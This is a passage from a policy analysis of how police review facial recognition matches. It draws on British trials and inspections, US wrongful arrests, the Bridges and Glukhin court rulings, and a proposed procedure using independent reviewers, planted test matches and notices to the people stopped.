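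The rule requiring agreement can lead officers to miss a wanted person, as nearly happened on 18 December. Two officers were looking at the same alert. One decided that the age difference was too great, but the other had already left the van and stopped the person, who was wanted. It was the only match that day that an identity check confirmed.

Officers at Romford carried handheld devices that were meant to add a second check. The devices received each alert at the same time as the control room, and also displayed candidates who scored below the threshold. Street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, but they often acted on one that it had rejected or was still discussing. On 14 February, they made the decisive choice at least five times and were right twice. According to Fussey and Murray, the control room had rejected the other three matches, although in their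 table they attribute one of these stops partly to the control room being too busy with the previous match.

One of the three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform, matched with a score of 0.56. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that he was not the wanted person. A researcher who saw the stop from close by described him as visibly distressed. The officers did not have to wait for the control room's decision, and had already stopped him when it correctly rejected the match.

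### What the Metropolitan Police reports now

The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among 2,077 in the year to September 2025, and 13 among about 2,400 between January and 7 September 2026. In the trials, at least 14 of 42 alerts were false. The force compiled the recent figures itself, whereas in the trials outside observers sat beside the officers and could record how they made decisions. The recent figures therefore support the claim that the system makes far fewer mistakes, but not that officers have become better at catching them.

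In its annual report for the year to September 2025, the force said that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. Whether this could be chance depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If the share was a quarter and false alerts fell at random, the probability of eight or more out of ten would be about 1 in 2,400. If it was half, the probability would be about 1 in 18. Black people made up about 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census, but their share near the cameras may have been much higher. The force cannot calculate that share from its own data, because the system deletes the faces of people who do not match.

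If one group makes up much of a watchlist, that could also produce such a result without any fault in the software, because members of that group have more lookalikes on the list. The effect on the people stopped would be the same.

By early November 2026, the force had not published an annual report for the following year, according to Biometric Update. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live facial recognition, although 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026, POST reports.

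Police forces in the EU publish few comparable figures. A trial in Berlin used volunteers as its watchlist, so it could measure the software without officers deciding whether to stop members of the public. British results are therefore the closest guide for an EU force, but they come from police with different rules, cameras and watchlists.

### The 2026 inspection of recorded-image searches

British police get far more matches from the searches of recorded images that they run every day. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises an inspection of these searches published in November 2026. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April.

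These searches normally involve two human checks. A trained operator examines the candidate list and passes a likely match to the investigator, who must find other evidence before acting on the match.

Most of the inspectors' criticism of match review concerned the investigator's role. Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but less experienced ones, who were more likely to request searches, often did not. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the technology and took "inappropriate investigative action", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. According to the inspectorate's own announcement, HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the technology also quickly identifies suspects and missing people and reduces the need to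 publish their pictures in appeals.

Some errors probably began before anyone saw a candidate list. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, relaying a report in the Guardian, says officers uploaded blurred photographs and frames with several faces. Some custody photographs that the police should have deleted were also still searchable, so a person in one of those photographs could become a suspect because they resemble someone else.

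The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the software's known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. This is weak reassurance, because few forces check their searches properly. They must audit 1% of them, and LBC reports what the 43 forces had done according to national police figures:

- 2 had audited the correct number
- 10 had audited more than they had to
- 7 had not appointed an auditor
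- 2 had an auditor who could not access the database
- 22 had sent no return or an incomplete one.

So 31 forces could not show that they had met the requirement. Even a complete audit might miss a wrongful arrest unless the auditor followed the case beyond the search to learn what happened to the suspect.

The inspectorate made 16 recommendations. It wants every force to have a policy on these searches by 30 June 2027. By the same date, it wants the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, to review the training of database users and cover the searches in national training for investigators. It also wants the Home Office to consider legislation and a statutory code of practice. By the end of 2027, it wants independent oversight, a new national system with mandatory training, and better data on how forces use the searches and on their results.

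The recommendation on data may matter most for match review. Forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. The inspectorate took this lack of information as a sign that forces might be missing opportunities, but it is equally consistent with the searches being less useful than the police believe. To settle this, records would have to include the candidates that operators rejected and the suspects whom investigators later cleared, as well as arrests.

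### What database users know about a match

Alongside the inspection, the Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update reports that about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

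Only 13% of eligible users answered the survey. Respondents may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues, which would make the true figures worse, but people with complaints about their training may also have been more likely to reply. The survey reached people with access to the database, who are the main audience for guidance and training. The investigators who receive a match and decide whether to arrest someone may therefore know less.

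Even when an operator compares faces carefully, an investigator can misunderstand the result. If the operator correctly describes a match as "possible" but the investigator reads it as "identified", the arrest depends on a comparison that nobody has corroborated. According to Big Brother Watch's summary of the inspection, some officers treated a score as entirely accurate, which is an extreme form of confusing similarity with probability.

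The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) reports 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches in 2023–24, or 2%. Many of the people in the probe images may not have been in the database, or the images may have been too poor. A Scottish operator therefore usually has to reject every face on the list. White's passport officers chose many wrong people in that situation. The review does not show how many of the 81 matches were correct.

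### The data regulator's audits

The ICO looked more at how forces govern the technology than at how well officers compare faces. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*, published in August 2026, reports 107 recommendations from five audits. The police accepted 93 in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The ICO planned to audit the Metropolitan Police later that year.

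Compliance was generally better for live systems than for searches of recorded images. The forces usually had a documented legal basis and used no more data than a live deployment needed. But they had to improve senior oversight and training, check the accuracy of their systems, and make sure the pictures they searched came from appropriate sources.

Greater Manchester Police was rated "reasonable" for live facial recognition but only "limited" for recorded images, because it had no policy for searching the national database and had not defined who did what. According to the Scottish review, the force made 5,290 such searches in 2023–24, about 14 a day. With that many searches and no defined roles, an operator can assume the investigator will check a match while the investigator assumes the operator already has.

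The difference between the two uses makes sense because many people can see what the police are doing with a facial recognition van in a shopping street, which has signs, a commander and often protesters beside it. One officer at a desk can search an archive, and the person whose face comes up may never know.

### Wrongful arrests

In the best-known case, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. They arrested him outside his house, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Kashmir Hill described the case in the New York Times in June 2020.

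An examiner at the Michigan State Police had searched a still from the shop's security camera against a database that included driving licence photographs, and the results included Williams. The report sent to Detroit warned that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest. Detectives then put his photograph in a line-up with five others and showed it to a security contractor. She picked him, but she had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen the thief only in the same video.

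Several people reviewed this match, and the decisive failure was the lack of independent corroboration. The detectives nominally followed the warning by looking for evidence beyond the software's result. But the contractor's choice added almost nothing, because she was comparing the same footage with the same lookalike. Nobody had checked where Williams was on the day of the theft.

A line-up can mislead even when the witness was present at the crime. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a robbery and carjacking, although she was eight months pregnant and visibly so. Facial recognition had suggested an old police photograph of her, and the victim picked it from a line-up of six. Prosecutors dropped the case the following month. The software had searched a large archive for a face like the one in the footage, so it is no surprise that the victim also found hers the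 most familiar. A line-up built around a facial recognition match is therefore much weaker evidence than one built around a suspect whom the police found by other means.

The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by January 2025. The count excludes later cases, such as the Tennessee grandmother's, and is a minimum because suspects can find out about the software only if police or prosecutors disclose it. The Post's reporters also examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence.

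Known British cases are fewer and less well documented. Big Brother Watch names Alvi Choudhury, whom the police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden in London who had to go to court. If the police followed the usual procedure, an operator accepted each match and an investigator failed to find out that it was wrong. In the roofer's case, prosecutors probably missed the error too, since they normally review the evidence before a trial.

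In a live deployment, officers' last chance to catch a false match is when they speak to the person on the street, and that check can fail too. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge after a false facial recognition alert. By his account, officers asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him during the half-hour stop, although he had shown them identity documents. They did not arrest him. If his account is right, the reviewers' mistake in accepting the match mattered less than the officers' decision to give the alert more weight than his documents.

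### The Bridges judgment

Police forces often respond to concerns about biased software by saying that an officer checks each match. The Court of Appeal in London considered this argument in August 2020, in Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police. Bridges believed that the force's cameras had scanned him at a peaceful protest against the arms trade and while he was Christmas shopping (Fussey and Murray, 2023).

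The court ruled for him on three points. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Its assessment of the effects on data protection was inadequate as a result. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their actions might discriminate. But the court rejected his argument that scanning him had been disproportionate.

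On the equality duty, South Wales Police argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges called this an important safeguard but did not accept that it satisfied the duty. The duty concerns how an authority makes its decisions, so a force must take reasonable steps to find out whether its software is biased, even if officers might later correct its errors. The judges added that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying others, as courts have long known from cases with honest but mistaken witnesses.

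The court found that the force had never tried to establish, either itself or through independent tests, whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was biased. The judges considered it understandable that the manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the force still had to meet its duty. They also noted that the force did not know the ethnicity or sex of the people whose faces the system had scanned and deleted. The Metropolitan Police's figures on false alerts also lack this information.

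The court left open whether human review could matter to the separate question of whether using the software actually discriminates. A force that relies on review to show that it does not discriminate would need to show how many false matches its officers catch in each group, and the published British figures do not include this.

In April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's rules by Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They had argued that the rules still left too much to officers' discretion. The case was about the rules, so the ruling does not show that the officers who stopped Thompson had reviewed the match well. The duty to test for bias still stands, because the High Court cannot overrule the Court of Appeal. Neither judgment binds courts in the EU.

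## How should match review be organised?

Neither EU law nor a finished European standard sets out a complete procedure for match review, so deployers have to assemble their own. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match separately. Practical advice comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, mainly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Neither document binds police forces. The 2025 paper offers no legal interpretation, and the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The most detailed police rules are American and date from Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, whom the city's police had wrongly arrested.

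A procedure should also state which rights it protects, because organisations tend to overlook some of them. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. Many providers relied on human oversight to reduce risks, but FRA says it is "not a blanket solution". Riehle's summary for criminal lawyers, *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), adds that organisations paid little attention to the presumption of innocence, fair trials and remedies. The interviews covered five fields, including education and policing, so they show that organisations neglect these rights but not how common this is among police forces.

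The table sets out a possible procedure for both kinds of facial recognition.

| Step | Search of recorded images | Live alert | Right it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the image | An examiner refuses a poor probe before the search | Staff check the watchlist photographs beforehand, and the operator rejects an unusable frame | Liberty |
| 2. Get a first verdict | An examiner compares the faces without seeing the score or anyone's criminal record | The operator does the same | Non-discrimination |
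| 3. Get a second verdict | Another examiner compares them without knowing the first verdict | A second operator, or an officer near the person, does so at the same time | Liberty |
| 4. Record the reason | Both examiners write down which features agree and differ | Both reviewers choose features from a short list or record a spoken reason | Fair trial |
| 5. Find independent evidence | Detectives look for evidence that does not come from the pictures | Officers establish who the person is and whether the police still want them | Liberty and fair trial |
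| 6. Let the person contest it | The suspect learns about the search and can challenge the match | Officers hand over a notice with a reference number | Effective remedy |

### Checking the image first

A blurred face lacks the details needed to rule out a lookalike, so the software and the reviewer are likely to make the same mistake, and a second reviewer may make it too. Refusing blurred pictures avoids these false matches.

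The Detroit rules appear in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), which includes the settlement. Before a search, an examiner must describe the quality of the probe image on a form and refuse the request if the image is unsuitable. The examiner must also refuse unless the police reasonably suspect that the person in the image had a role in a robbery, a sexual assault, an aggravated assault, a homicide or a first-degree home invasion. If the search produces a lead, the report must show the image both as the police received it and after any editing, because an edit such as sharpening a blurred jawline may add a feature the person does not have.

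The police will lose some leads by setting a minimum image quality, since security camera images are often poor. A force can choose the minimum by testing its examiners. It could take pairs of photographs known to show the same person or different people, blur them step by step, and find the point at which the examiners do little better than guessing.

### Two verdicts that do not influence each other

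The first reviewer should see the two faces and, because faces change over the years, the dates of the photographs. The reviewer should not see the similarity score, the rank on the candidate list, the suspected offence or any criminal record. In the experiments described earlier, a machine's decision and a mention of past crimes both changed people's choices. Hiding criminal records also helps prevent discrimination, because people from heavily policed groups are more likely to have one.

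The EDPS suggests asking operators for their own judgment before they see the system's answer, at least when the task is not urgent. It gives the example of some hospitals, where radiologists examine a scan before they see the software's opinion. The EDPS checklist also includes showing confidence scores next to the system's outputs. An interface can do both by showing the score only after the reviewer has recorded a judgment. If the reviewer then changes a "no" to a "yes" because of the score, the "no" should still count, because otherwise the software influences the result twice, once directly and once through the reviewer.

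Hiding the score deprives reviewers of useful information, because good software compares faces better than most people do. But the system has already used the score in reporting the match, and the reviewer's judgement adds the most when it is independent of the system's result.

It is hard to keep the second reviewer's decision independent of the first. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which a second person reviews the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which both judge at the same time without knowing each other's answer. A sequential check takes less work if the second reviewer receives only the matches that the first has confirmed, but the second reviewer then knows that a colleague has already said yes. A force that cannot have every match reviewed twice could also send the second reviewer some rejected matches, without marking which are which.

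In an invented example, each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If two reviewers judge independently and both must confirm, the share of false matches that gets through is

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

Now suppose that the second reviewer copies the first half the time and otherwise judges alone. Three times as many get through:

0.20 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 12%

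Requiring two confirmations also loses true matches. If two reviewers each independently confirm 90% of true matches, both confirm 81%, so the force loses 19%. The table includes a variant in which a third independent reviewer decides when the first two disagree.

| Rule in the invented example | False matches confirmed | True matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both must confirm, but the second copies half the time | 12% | 14.5% |
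| Both must confirm, and they judge independently | 4% | 19% |
| A third independent reviewer settles disagreements | 10.4% | 2.8% |

With a third reviewer, the procedure lets through fewer false matches and keeps more true ones than a single reviewer would. Compared with requiring both of two reviewers to confirm, it would let through about 6 more of every 100 false matches and keep about 16 more of every 100 true ones. This could be a reasonable trade-off in a search of recorded images, where detectives still have to find other evidence. It would probably satisfy the AI Act's wording too, since two people would have confirmed the match. It is unsuitable if officers will arrest someone within minutes. The procedure also works only if the force stops at three reviewers, because a force that keeps asking will eventually find a second one who agrees.

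For live alerts, the choice between parallel and sequential review affects where officers have to stand. If each reviewer needs 20 seconds, Anna walks about 27 metres during parallel review. Sequential review takes 40 seconds, in which she walks about 53 metres and may reach the train. At Romford, the alert rightly went to the control room and to officers on the street at the same time, but the street officers could act alone. The software should release the instruction to approach someone only after both reviewers have confirmed the match.

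### Reasons that others can check

If a reviewer writes only "looks like the same man", nobody else can check the reasoning. A useful reason might mention a scar above the left eyebrow in both pictures, ears of the same shape, and a difference in the nose that could come from the camera lens. If the scar turns out to be a shadow, a colleague or a defence lawyer can see the mistake. This supports the right to a fair trial, because the accused can dispute a claim about a scar much more easily than a general impression.

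A detailed note does not prove careful work, because reviewers may still decide at a glance and think of reasons afterwards. The note is more useful if the reviewer has to list the probe's distinctive features before seeing the candidate face, which makes it harder to notice only the features that agree.

A police force should require as much explanation for confirming a match as for rejecting one. If only rejections need an explanation, operators can save time by confirming every match. Operators handling live alerts have no time to type, but they can tap features such as "ears" and "hairline" on a list or speak for a few seconds. The log should also record each verdict, its time and any change made after the score appeared. These details go beyond the minimum in Article 12 of the AI Act.

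### Evidence from outside the pictures

Even two careful confirmations address only whether two faces look alike, which is not enough for an arrest. Eurasia Review proposes asking what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the offence if the name suggested by the algorithm were removed from the file. A phone record placing the suspect at the shop would pass this test, but a second officer's opinion of the same picture would not.

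Detroit's rules come close to meeting this test. Detectives may not make an arrest or ask for an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead, even if a witness has also picked the person from a line-up. They need additional independent and reliable evidence, such as DNA or cell phone data. For either step, they also need prior written approval from their own commanding officer and from the commander of investigations.

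The rules on line-ups address most of the mistakes in the Williams case. The woman who picked Williams had only seen a recording, so now only someone who saw the offender in person may view a line-up. The police had based the line-up on a facial recognition lead, so now a supervisor must first confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect. The line-up may not contain a photograph that came from the facial recognition search. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, and the witness records how confident they are.

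Some invented figures show why a line-up adds so little after a facial recognition search. Suppose a witness picks the real offender 60% of the time. If the police found an innocent suspect by other means, the witness might pick that person only by chance, or one time in six with six photographs. A guilty suspect is then 3.6 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one. If the software chose the innocent suspect because of a close resemblance to the offender, the witness might pick that person half the time, and a guilty suspect is only 1.2 times as likely to be picked. The identification then gives the detectives almost no new information, even if the witness is just as honest and sure.

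Detectives should also look for evidence that the match is wrong. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma on a Maryland warrant after a false match. According to her lawyers, she spent six months in jail although she had never been to Maryland. Checking where she was at the time of the crime might have prevented that.

In *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, the American Civil Liberties Union, which helped represent Robert Williams, calls the outcome the strongest policy of any US police department. That is the winning side's opinion, but the rules do have unusual force because the federal court can enforce them until June 2028. They are weaker on match review. A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on each lead, but the rules don't require the second examiner to judge without knowing the first one's choice. Detroit's police must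 report to their civilian board every week how many leads the searches produced, but not how many proved wrong.

A live alert usually concerns someone the police already have grounds to look for, so the evidence needed is different. Officers have to check Anna's identity card or fingerprints to establish that she is the wanted woman, and confirm that the warrant is still valid. If her card shows another name and nothing suggests that it is forged, officers should disregard the alert.

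### A way to contest the match

People cannot complain about a match if they do not know that it happened. Officers who stop someone after an alert should therefore tell the person about the match and hand over a notice with the time, the place, a reference number and an address for complaints. The police should keep the two matched pictures until the deadline for complaints has passed.

Someone who did not confirm the match should handle the complaint and repeat the comparison, if possible with a new photograph of Anna. If the match was wrong, the force has to correct every file the match reached, count the error in its statistics and prevent the same pair of pictures from triggering another alert. The EDPS also wants organisations to tell people how their complaints have changed the system. That would help the force too, since complaints reveal mistakes that its reviewers missed.

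Article 86 of the AI Act supports part of this by giving people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system, which includes RBI. The deployer must explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Recorded reasons would let a force tell Anna that two people compared her with a photograph and which features misled them, when it could otherwise say little more than that its software flagged her.

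The right covers only decisions that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. An arrest qualifies, but a one-minute conversation might not. EU or national law can restrict the right, for instance to avoid alerting a suspect during a police investigation, and the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The deployer does not have to reverse a decision after explaining it, so Anna would still need the complaint procedure, a regulator or a court.

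In a criminal case, the defence needs the information. Under the Detroit settlement, prosecutors must receive the report on the search whenever they bring charges in a case where the police used the technology, and police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers about it, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The report states the date of the photograph that the search returned and how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. If the database holds six photographs of the accused and the software ranked only one of them highly, a defence lawyer can reasonably ask why the other five were weaker matches.

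### Choosing and supporting reviewers

The choice of reviewers matters as much as their number. In the invented example, a single reviewer who wrongly confirms only 10% of false matches does better than an ordinary pair that confirms 12% because the second reviewer copies the first in half of cases. A force should therefore choose reviewers by testing them, preferably on candidate lists full of lookalikes, since years of service did not predict accuracy among Australian passport officers. The EDPS checklist also recommends regularly testing operators without the system's help, which would show whether long use of the software has weakened their judgment.

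Training should include cases in which the system was wrong. The EDPS cites research on industrial process control in which people who experienced failures during training relied less blindly on automation. Detroit's detectives learn how poor lighting and camera angles affect a search, and that studies have found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin. Reviewers should get new training after a software update, because the new version may make different mistakes from those they have learned to look for.

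The EDPS gives no minimum time per match, and the right amount depends on the task. A force can set its own minimum by testing reviewers on image pairs with known answers under different time limits, then choosing the shortest limit beyond which their performance stops improving. Longer reviews are often feasible. Greater Manchester Police ran roughly 14 searches a day on the national database in 2023–24. At that rate, two examiners spending ten minutes each on every search would need less than five hours in total. The EDPS checklist also includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review and rest periods after demanding decisions.

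Reviewers also need to be able to reject a match without harming their careers. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. The EDPS also reports experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A police reviewer may feel a similar loyalty to a detective who badly wants a suspect. It would help if the reviewer did not know which detective had asked for the search and did not report to that detective's boss.

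Under the checklist, operators should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and organisations should look for the causes of a failure instead of a scapegoat. Detroit's policy, which makes any violation of its facial recognition rules a ground for dismissal, is compatible with this. It applies to people who break the rules, such as a detective who searches for a protester, and not to an examiner who followed the procedure but misjudged two similar faces. If a force also dismissed people for honest mistakes, its reviewers would have a reason to hide them.

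### Planted matches and override rates

A reviewer's everyday work rarely shows how good they are, because few matches are false and nobody checks the identity of people whose matches the reviewer rejects. A police force can test reviewers by mixing in pairs of faces for which it already knows the correct answer. The EDPS describes a similar practice in airport security, where software adds pictures of fictional weapons to the X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they found or missed them.

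The planted false matches should be as difficult as real ones, so the force should take them from the system's own high-scoring lookalikes. It should also plant true matches, which could use photographs of volunteers, or reviewers will learn that rejecting is the safe answer. In live operations, a planted alert must not send officers after a real passer-by. Control room staff in the London trials sometimes radioed descriptions while still deciding, so a planted match could have led to a real stop. A force should plant matches in live operations only if the software can intercept the verdict before anyone speaks to the street team.

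Ten planted false matches may be too few to reveal a serious problem. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 20% of false matches has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of making no mistakes on ten. With 100, the same reviewer will usually wrongly confirm between 12 and 28, which is enough to recognise the problem. At a minute each, reviewing 100 takes less than two hours, spread over several months.

A force needs about 200 planted false matches per ethnic group to reliably detect a difference between reviewer error rates of 10% for one group and 20% for another. It can pool results across its reviewers, so no one reviewer needs to see every planted match. This test guards against discrimination more directly than a promise that a trained person looks at every match.

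Planted matches can also reveal whether one reviewer is copying another. In the invented example, independent reviewers give the same answer to 68% of planted false matches (0.2² + 0.8²). If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's answer half the time, the figure rises to 84%. The EDPS checklist recommends documenting how often operators agree, and checking for copying is a good use of that record.

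Override rates, or how often reviewers reject the system's output, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask how independent their judgment was, but the high rate does not prove carelessness, because the system may have been right most of the time.

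In facial recognition, a target for overrides can reward mistakes. Suppose one match in 185 is false, as in the Metropolitan Police log, and the reviewer from the invented example checks the matches. That reviewer rejects about 10% of all matches and would meet a 10% target, but 96% of those rejections are wrong because nearly all the matches are true. A reviewer who never rejects anything still deserves attention. Someone who rejects 10% of true matches would have about a 0.5% chance of rejecting none in 50 matches. A reviewer with no rejections may be unusually good or may not be looking, and planted matches can show which.

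A very high override rate suggests a problem with the software instead. At the invented station with the lower threshold, the careful operator rejected 31 of 45 alerts a day. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a flawed design and should not be used until it is fixed. The station should raise its threshold before hiring more operators.

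### What an inspector can measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways to inspect human oversight. Checklists are cheap and can establish that a stop button exists or that staff attended a course, but an organisation can tick every item while its reviewers miss most errors. Experiments can show whether people notice wrong outputs and override them correctly, but they cost more, need specialists and may not apply to another workplace. The paper suggests combining the two, using experiments where checklists give no clear result. It is a position paper and tests neither method.

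According to the paper, some things remain hard to measure, such as how well a reviewer understands a system's limits. Fairness has several definitions, and an organisation cannot always satisfy them all at once. If the software makes more errors about one group, an inspector who compares the reviewers' error rates may find no discrimination, while one who counts the people stopped would find it. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test after changes to staff or software.

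Planted pairs have a known answer, so a police force can use them to measure how accurate its reviewers are and has little excuse for not doing so. The results do not show, however, whether officers were right to stop someone they had correctly identified.

A European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 for comment until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and not specific to any sector. A provider could use it to design the review screen, but it is unlikely to specify how many seconds a police reviewer needs for a comparison or how many false matches a reviewer may confirm.

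The international standard ISO/IEC 42105 applies to all organisations and covers the whole life of an AI system. It is in the final production steps before publication, according to ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. It recommends measures but does not require them. An inspector who wants to know how well a force's reviewers work will therefore have to ask for their results on planted matches, which neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act expressly requires the force to collect.

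## Which rights does match review leave unprotected, and who decides on use?

Match review protects people whom the system wrongly flags. It does not protect the privacy of the thousands whom the system scans without an alert, or help someone whom the police correctly identify at a peaceful demonstration. Protecting these people depends on the earlier decision about whether to use the system at all, which is part of human-in-command oversight. For live police use, the AI Act divides that decision among national parliaments, judges and the police. A shop owner can make it largely alone, within the limits of data protection law.

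### People scanned without an alert

On an ordinary day at the hypothetical station, the cameras scan 40,000 faces and raise nine alerts, four of them false. Perfect review would spare four people a stop but make no difference to the 39,991 who triggered no alert. At the Metropolitan Police's recent false alert rate, review could help at most one passer-by in 300,000.

Police forces usually answer that the system deletes everyone else's data. According to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office publishes LFR privacy assessment for immigration enforcement*, the Home Office concedes that scanning faces in public interferes with private life, but considers the interference limited because the system immediately deletes the data of anyone who triggers no alert.

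Deletion matters, because a record of everyone who used the station each day would be far more intrusive. But passers-by have to trust that it happens, and a court may still find that the scan interfered with their rights. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2018 that automatic number plate checks interfere with the rights of every driver they cover, even if the system finds no match and deletes the plate at once. It reasoned that people in a free society should normally be able to travel without the state recording them or making them feel constantly watched. This seems to apply even more to faces, because people can avoid number plate checks by not driving but can't easily avoid showing their faces in public.

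Courts disagree about how to weigh a small interference with very many people. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal in London considered the effect on each passer-by negligible and held that it did not become weightier just because many others were affected too. For live police use, the AI Act instead requires police to consider the consequences for all persons concerned, including their scale, according to the text reproduced by Prighter, a data protection compliance firm. The Act's approach fits the decision to deploy better, because a superintendent authorises one scan of 40,000 people, not 40,000 separate scans. However, scale alone cannot make an interference unlawful, since ticket inspections on busy trains also affect many people and are lawful.

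People who don't know that a camera scanned them cannot challenge misuse of their data, as FRA warned in a 2019 paper. The table shows where match review helps and where it doesn't.

| Right | How RBI can affect it | Does match review help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Police stop or arrest the wrong person | Yes, if reviewers notice the error | A stricter threshold and independent evidence |
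| Private life and data protection | The system processes the faces of everyone who passes | No | Fewer and shorter deployments, and deletion |
| Assembly and expression | People stay away, or police identify those who come | No | A rule against use at peaceful demonstrations |
| Non-discrimination | False matches, watchlists or camera locations burden some groups more | Only with false matches | Tests of the software and checks on lists and locations |
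| Effective remedy | People never learn that police searched for or scanned them | Only if reviewers' records reach them | Notices and public reports |

### When a correct match does the harm

Five pro-Palestinian activists are on trial in Stuttgart for allegedly breaking into the Ulm site of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. According to *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, a state police officer said he had analysed images of a registered demonstration in Ulm. He identified two of the defendants and four other people, whom nobody has connected with the case. The investigation file contains these four people's photographs, names, dates of birth and addresses. One note suggests that a person probably attended because they were born in Gaza.

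The officer said he was following a "principle of completeness" and wanted to see whom else the computer could recognise. David Werdermann, a lawyer at the German civil liberties organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, replied that no such principle lets the police identify everyone who has ever demonstrated alongside a suspect. He considers the search unlawful without concrete signs that the four were accomplices. The state police declined to comment on the ongoing trial but said that the law governs how they collect personal data.

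Nothing in the report suggests that the software misidentified any of the four people. Two careful reviewers would presumably have confirmed all four matches, and the file would have been just as intrusive. Protecting the four would have required someone to ask why the police wanted their names.

In Austria, the data protection authority did consider whether such a search was lawful, and it ruled the police's actions unlawful. According to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, police had compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and investigated a person who turned out to be innocent. This account comes from epicenter.works, the digital rights organisation that filed the complaint and won.

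The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a correct identification in Glukhin v Russia, decided in July 2023. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. The police found pictures of this online, worked out who he was and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for demonstrating alone with the figure without giving notice. The Russian government never clearly confirmed that police had used facial recognition, but the judges inferred it, partly because nothing else explained how police had found him so quickly.

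The court held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. Russian law barely limited when and against whom the police could use the technology, and his offence was minor and endangered nobody. The judges required a high level of justification for facial recognition, and the highest for live use. They accepted that police need modern techniques to fight crime, so the judgment is not a general ban. Every EU country has signed the European Convention on Human Rights, which the court interprets, so an equally open-ended law in any of them would be vulnerable to the same challenge.

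### How many people would stay away?

Researchers cannot easily count the people who avoid demonstrations for fear of identification. FRA surveyed people about such concerns for its report *Remote Biometric Identification for Law Enforcement Purposes*, published on 30 September 2026. According to the Spanish news agency EFE's article *La UE alerta de la poca transparencia y regulación* (Sánchez Solís, 2026), FRA surveyed about 1,000 people who were attending events or passing through public spaces. Of these, 37% feared that someone might use the data for unauthorised purposes, and 29% said that knowing the technology was in use could lead them not to join a demonstration.

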